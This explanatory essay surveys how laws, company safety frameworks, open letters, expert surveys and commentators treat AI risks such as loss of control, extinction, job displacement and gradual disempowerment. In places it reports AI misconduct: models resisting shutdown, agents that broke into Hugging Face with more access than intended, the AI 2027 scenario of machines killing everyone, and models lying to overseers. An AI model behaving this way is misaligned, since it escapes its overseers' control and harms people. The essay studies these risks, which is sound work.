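California's SB 53, a law on advanced AI that Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, defines a catastrophic risk as one in which a model could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Such incidents include a model evading the control of its developer or user. Because the harm must come from a single incident, the definition excludes gradual changes, such as a thousand firms replacing a million workers with AI over ten years.

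US Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. According to Common Dreams, the bill, which has not become law, would prohibit superintelligent systems, pause advanced AI development until federal safety rules exist, and create a cabinet-level agency to oversee the technology.

### What companies put in their safety rules

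The main developers' safety frameworks follow the same pattern as the EU code. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, in its April 2025 version, tracks biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement. To qualify for tracking, a harm must be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or irremediable. A slow fall in demand for workers would meet the last criterion only if it were irreversible, which nobody would know until late in the decline.

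Google DeepMind extended its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025 to models that might interfere with their operators' ability to direct or shut them down. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy covers weapons and the automation of AI research. The company said in June 2026 that fully self-improving AI systems "also might increase the risks of humans losing control over AI systems", as quoted in Attack of the Fanboy's *Why Did Anthropic Researcher Jacob Coxon Resign?*

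All three companies therefore have rules that bear on loss of control, but none has a rule against releasing a model because it would replace too many people. A practical reason is that a developer can test in a laboratory whether its model helps someone build a weapon, but not how the model would affect the labour market. Nor does any company cause mass unemployment alone.

In a 2025 letter, which SVDaily's *Zuckerberg Promotes Superintelligence at Meta* (2025) reprints, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, accused others in the industry of wanting to automate all valuable work, after which humanity would "live on a dole of its output". That arrangement closely resembles the economy of *Player Piano*. He proposed a personal superintelligence for everyone instead, but didn't explain how its owner would earn a living in competition with automated firms.

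OpenAI has published a policy paper on the same problem. Its proposals, which Koetsier lists in *Surviving SuperIntelligence*, include measures against dangerous concentrations of power and a new way to distribute the wealth AI creates. Koetsier also notes the cynical view that the company is managing its public image. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, opens his essay *The Adolescence of Technology* with a scene from a science fiction story in which a woman wants to ask aliens how they survived their technological adolescence. He titled the section on economic disruption "Player piano". An essay doesn't commit a company to anything, though breaking a safety framework can at least embarrass one.

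### What people signed

In May 2023, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The statement did not mention jobs or disempowerment.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from technology, released the *Statement on Superintelligence* on 22 October 2025. The statement calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and controllably. An accompanying paragraph of context lists concerns ranging from "human economic obsolescence and disempowerment" to extinction. The statement soon had almost 65,000 signatures, including those of eight Nobel laureates.

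The statement itself calls for the ban, but obsolescence appears only in the context, so a signature is good evidence that someone wants the ban but weak evidence of why. One signatory argued in the forum post *The perpetual technological cage* that everyone would share the risks of superintelligence developed without a global consensus, but not the benefits. That reason for a ban would hold even if extinction were impossible.

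Economists produced their own letter on 13 July 2026. Erik Brynjolfsson, Ajay Agrawal, Anton Korinek and Tom Cunningham organised it, and sixteen Nobel laureates signed it (Stanford Digital Economy Lab, *We Must Act Now*, 2026). The signatories write that AI "may become radically more powerful over the next 10 years" and could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, in far less time. The consequences they list, as quoted by AP, include both "large-scale job displacement" and major gains in living standards. They want to steer AI "in a direction that complements humans" (Stone Center, *We Must Act Now*, 2026).

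The letter warns of disruption but doesn't predict that human labour will lose its place in production. Large-scale displacement could mean that ten million people must change jobs, which has happened before. Mordecai Kurz, a Stanford economist who signed the letter, told AI Tech Brief's *AI's economic reckoning* that it was "too weak" because it sets out no principle for governments to follow. Its vagueness probably helped to gather signatures from people who disagree about the forecast. A month earlier, The Wall Street Journal had asked 16 leading economists about AI's net effect on jobs. Half expected no change, five expected losses and three expected gains, according to beSpacific's *We Must Act Now* (2026).

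Also in July, more than 1,300 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Their letter is about how fast machines take over AI research, the step that Good's intelligence explosion depends on.

### What the surveys asked

AI Impacts, a research group, ran the largest survey of AI researchers in late 2023, with 2,778 respondents. One group of respondents estimated the probability of future AI advances causing "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Their median answer was 5%. The mean was higher, at about 16%, because a minority gave very high figures.

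News reports often describe this as a 5% chance of extinction, but the question also covers permanent disempowerment. A researcher who puts extinction at 5% and disempowerment at zero would answer 5%, but so might one who puts extinction at 0.1% and disempowerment at 4.9%. The first fears an event like the end of *R.U.R.*, while the second mostly fears a comfortable future in which people decide nothing.

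A different group estimated the probability of the same outcome resulting from "human inability to control future advanced AI systems", and their median was 10%. The two medians can't both be right, because the second is higher even though failures of control are only some of the ways AI could cause the outcome. Mentioning a specific cause probably made the danger easier to imagine.

The survey has the same weakness on obsolescence. Some researchers estimated when machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers, and others estimated the same for every *occupation*. Both groups had to ignore work for which being human is itself an advantage, such as jury service, and to consider only what was feasible, not whether anyone would adopt it. They gave an even chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations. Occupations consist of tasks, so the dates should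 be about the same, and the 69-year gap makes neither much use as a forecast.

AI Impacts also asked how much concern each of eleven scenarios deserved. In one, nearly full automation leaves most people economically powerless, and in another it makes them struggle to find meaning. Few official documents treat these as separate problems. The most common worry was the spread of false information, which 86% of respondents called a substantial or extreme concern.

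In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute defined extinction as a fall in the human population to below 5,000, and a catastrophe as the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years.

| Median probability by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes a catastrophe | 12% | 2.1% |
| AI causes human extinction | 3% | 0.38% |

Superforecasters are people with unusually good records in earlier forecasting contests. Months of argument between them and the experts hardly narrowed their disagreement. The superforecasters' record is a reason to prefer their lower estimates of extinction risk, but it comes from questions that resolve within a few years, and they have since done badly on AI. They gave a 2.3% chance that an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave 8.6%. Two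 systems reached that standard in July 2025. This doesn't show that the superforecasters are wrong about extinction, but estimates that are low because they assume slow progress now deserve less trust.

Neither tournament question covers disempowerment. If people survived under machines that made every decision, forecasters who had given extinction no chance would score perfectly.

The table below sorts the main scenarios by the recognition they have.

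| Scenario | Kind of recognition | Documents |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | Official report, law, company policy | International AI Safety Report 2026; SB 53; EU code of practice; Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework |
| Widespread job loss | Official report, open letter | International AI Safety Report 2026; the economists' letter (Stanford Digital Economy Lab) |
| Loss of skill and judgement | Official report | International AI Safety Report 2026 |
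| Extinction | Open letters, expert surveys | Center for AI Safety statement; *Statement on Superintelligence*; the AI Impacts survey; the 2022 forecasting tournament |
| Economic obsolescence | Open letter, expert survey | *Statement on Superintelligence*; the AI Impacts survey |
| Life without purpose | Expert survey | The AI Impacts survey |
| Humans kept as pets | Fiction and remarks alone | "With Folded Hands"; Shannon's interview in Omni |
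| Machines as worthy successors | Fiction and remarks alone | Clarke's essay in Playboy; Sutton's 2025 interview |

Gradual disempowerment is hard to place in this scheme. The *Statement on Superintelligence* mentions disempowerment without specifying how it would happen. The argument for gradual disempowerment appeared in a position paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning, a leading AI conference (Kulveit et al., 2025). Reviewers accept a position paper when they think its argument deserves debate, so acceptance doesn't imply that they agree with its conclusion. Jay Chooi, who runs a company that tracks the abilities of robots, told CBS News that gradual disempowerment is at the top of his list of dangers.

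### Hubinger, Wang and Acemoglu

On 9 September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote on X that AI "could kill all humans" and that he personally put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade. He was responding to the resignation of his colleague Jacob Coxon, who had accused Anthropic and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* quotes Hubinger as writing that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and isn't clearly on track to find one. He later added that the risk from today's models is low, and Financial Express' *AI could kill all humans* notes that the 10% figure is not Anthropic's.

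Hubinger's 10% risk over ten years is about 1% a year. The tournament experts' 3% by 2100, spread evenly, is about 0.04% a year, so his rate is more than 25 times theirs. He has seen four more years of AI progress than they had, and he works at a company with unpublished results. But he gave no calculation, and people who believe AI could kill everyone are more likely to choose his job. His post is probably not advertising, since few companies would want to publicize that they have no plan.

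Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, is more concerned about people losing control than about people dying. In a post on X on 22 November, quoted in TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence*, he wrote that "superintelligence is arriving" and that people shouldn't accept a "handover" of society to AI. He thinks models already have the intelligence to surpass people in every field, and lack only specialised know-how, experiments and what he calls plumbing. He argued that machines should soon be able to automate AI research because it is much less intellectually demanding than the Riemann hypothesis (ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026)).

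This last step is weak, because models are still much better at proofs that a computer can check than at designing their own research. The know-how Wang treats as a detail may be most of the job. Will Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, agreed with the thrust of the post but complained that Wang never said Meta would slow down or that government should make it. Wang did not address this complaint in his follow-up, but wrote that the path is "not inevitable" and praised Meta's work on safety.

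Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist and Nobel laureate, has different worries, and headlines have made him sound inconsistent. He told the CBS programme *60 Minutes* in October that American unemployment could triple within ten years. This is a worst case, in which businesses and policymakers do nothing, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Could Triple Unemployment In Next Decade, Warns Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu*. If unemployment started at 4%, tripling would leave 88% of the workforce employed. That would be a severe depression, but far short of the almost complete replacement of working horses by machines.

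He went further in an interview with the German magazine Der Spiegel, saying that there would be no labour market left if the industry even came close to superintelligence, which might happen within ten years (Tatar-inform's *Нобелевский лауреат спрогнозировал исчезновение рынка труда из-за развития ИИ*). But he has calculated that AI will raise productivity by only about 0.55% over a decade, and that firms can profitably automate about 5% of present tasks. These statements are consistent if the low figures are his forecast for AI with its present limits, and the disappearance of the labour market is what he expects if the companies achieve what they are aiming for.

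Acemoglu doesn't rule out extinction, but in September he said in elDiarioAR's *Daron Acemoglu, Nobel de Economía* that it isn't the main threat. He uses "loss of control" to mean that voters and elected officials are losing control to a handful of companies. The EU code doesn't cover this kind of loss of control, because a model that obeyed its owner perfectly could make it worse. In *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI*, collected by Gans (2026), Acemoglu suggests that laboratories may be building "distorted intelligence" rather than superintelligence, and warns against confusing goal-driven behaviour with intelligence, since insects have it too. Insects can still do a lot of damage, so his argument changes the explanation of the danger more than its size.

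The economist Kaushik Basu is also concerned about who owns AI. He writes in Mint that rule by a few very rich people with powerful AI is a more realistic scenario than AI agents turning on their creators.

### What the sceptics dispute

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, gave the fullest alternative view in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They argue that organisations can be slow to use a technology even when it is very capable. Electricity took decades to change factories because owners had to redesign the buildings and the work, and they expect AI to be adopted slowly too, especially where mistakes have serious consequences. They think this would give people time to adapt, and that many jobs would turn into supervising and controlling AI systems. They also argue that intelligence doesn't by itself give a system power, because it has only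 the access that people give it. They would therefore rely on audits, monitoring and limits on access, which don't require the overseer to be as clever as the machine.

Much of this depends on how quickly AI advances and spreads. Only a minority of American firms use AI so far, which supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view of it as a normal technology. The agents that broke into Hugging Face are evidence against that view, because they had more access than anyone had meant to give them. In *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint article of November 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor and several researchers who expect superintelligence soon agreed that AGI would not be a normal technology if it arrived and spread in the next few years. They also agreed that alignment is unsolved and that AI shouldn't control critical systems. They disagree mainly about whether such a machine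 is coming.

Yann LeCun, who left Meta to found his own company, thinks that language models won't lead to human-level intelligence because they learn from text and lack a model of the physical world. The Riemann proof has made it harder to argue that such models can't reason, but it is little evidence of whether they could do physical work such as repairing a boiler. LeCun expects a different kind of machine to surpass people eventually, so his argument delays economic obsolescence without ruling it out.

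Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has long argued that language models are unreliable and that companies exaggerate their progress, but he still wants strict regulation. In a 2023 essay, *AI risk ≠ AGI risk*, he pointed out that an unreliable system can do great harm if enough people connect it to enough things. In 2025 he said he had raised his estimate of the chance of human extinction from about 1% to 3%, the median estimate of the experts in the 2022 tournament.

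A few critics reject the premise. The physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein wrote in response to Wang that "there is no risk superintelligence is coming" and that the danger lies with the people who control the software. Her second claim doesn't depend on the first, because governments can already use AI for surveillance, whether or not more intelligent systems follow.

### What a story can prove

Acemoglu says that the people who build AI read too much science fiction, and mostly the same books. In *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (2007), Eliezer Yudkowsky explained why it is a mistake to argue from such books. He pointed out that viewers of the *Terminator* films did not expect a nuclear war on 29 August 1997, the date given in the films. Yet people who bring up the films in discussions of AI often reason as if the events had really happened on another planet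 much like Earth.

Probability theory makes the objection exact. If *H* is a scenario and *E* is a piece of evidence, then

odds of *H* after seeing *E* = odds before × P(*E* if *H* is true) / P(*E* if *H* is false)

Čapek would have written *R.U.R.* in 1920 whether or not robots were going to destroy humanity a century or two later, so the play's existence doesn't change the odds that they will. Vonnegut had watched a milling machine replace skilled machinists at General Electric before he wrote *Player Piano*. The machine is evidence that skilled workers can be replaced, but it would be equally strong evidence if he had never written the novel.

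Stories also mislead because writers choose plots that make good drama. A plot needs a long conflict and a hero with some chance of winning, so a superintelligence that won in an afternoon would make a poor film, as would one that inspectors caught and switched off in testing. Adding detail makes a plot feel more real but less likely to happen. If a plot has ten steps, and each has an 80% chance of following from the last, the whole plot has only about an 11% chance.

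Stories are much better at testing claims about what is possible. "With Folded Hands" is a good answer to the claim that a machine will be safe if its only aim is to protect people from harm, because its humanoids follow that rule perfectly and nobody would want to live with them. The reader can check this reasoning without knowing whether anyone will build such a machine. *Player Piano* similarly answers the claim that an income is all displaced workers could want, though we need evidence from places like Marienthal to learn how real people respond.

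Scenario writers try to keep this benefit and add forecasts that readers can check. The best-known example is *AI 2027* (2025), by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four colleagues. It follows a fictional company month by month as its AI systems take over AI research. It has two endings, one in which the companies race ahead and the machines kill everyone, and another in which the companies slow down and a small committee ends up with enormous power. The group drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people played governments and companies.

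They defend the method by comparing it to an army that plays out a war it can't predict. Writing down the whole sequence exposes gaps that a general argument hides, such as who would notice that a model was lying and what they could do that week. Dates also allow people to keep score. By the group's own later reckoning, AI progress in 2025 ran at roughly two-thirds of the scenario's pace, a correction that nobody could make to *R.U.R.*

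Vivid detail makes a scenario useful, but also more persuasive than its evidence warrants. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that Vice President JD Vance read *AI 2027*, and he has probably read few labour-market surveys as closely. In July 2026 Kokotajlo, his co-author Thomas Larsen and four others published a plan to spread the development of superintelligence over perhaps a decade. A reader can support that plan without believing either ending of *AI 2027*, because its merit depends on whether the extra years would help.

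Fiction may also affect the outcome directly. Amodei worries that models trained on many stories of AI rebellion could pick up expectations about how an AI behaves. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested a related idea by training small language models on different mixtures of text about AI. Adding many documents in which AI systems behave well cut the share of misaligned answers in their tests from 45% to 9%, while adding documents about AI behaving badly raised it somewhat. The models only answered questions, and much larger models that act for days might respond differently.
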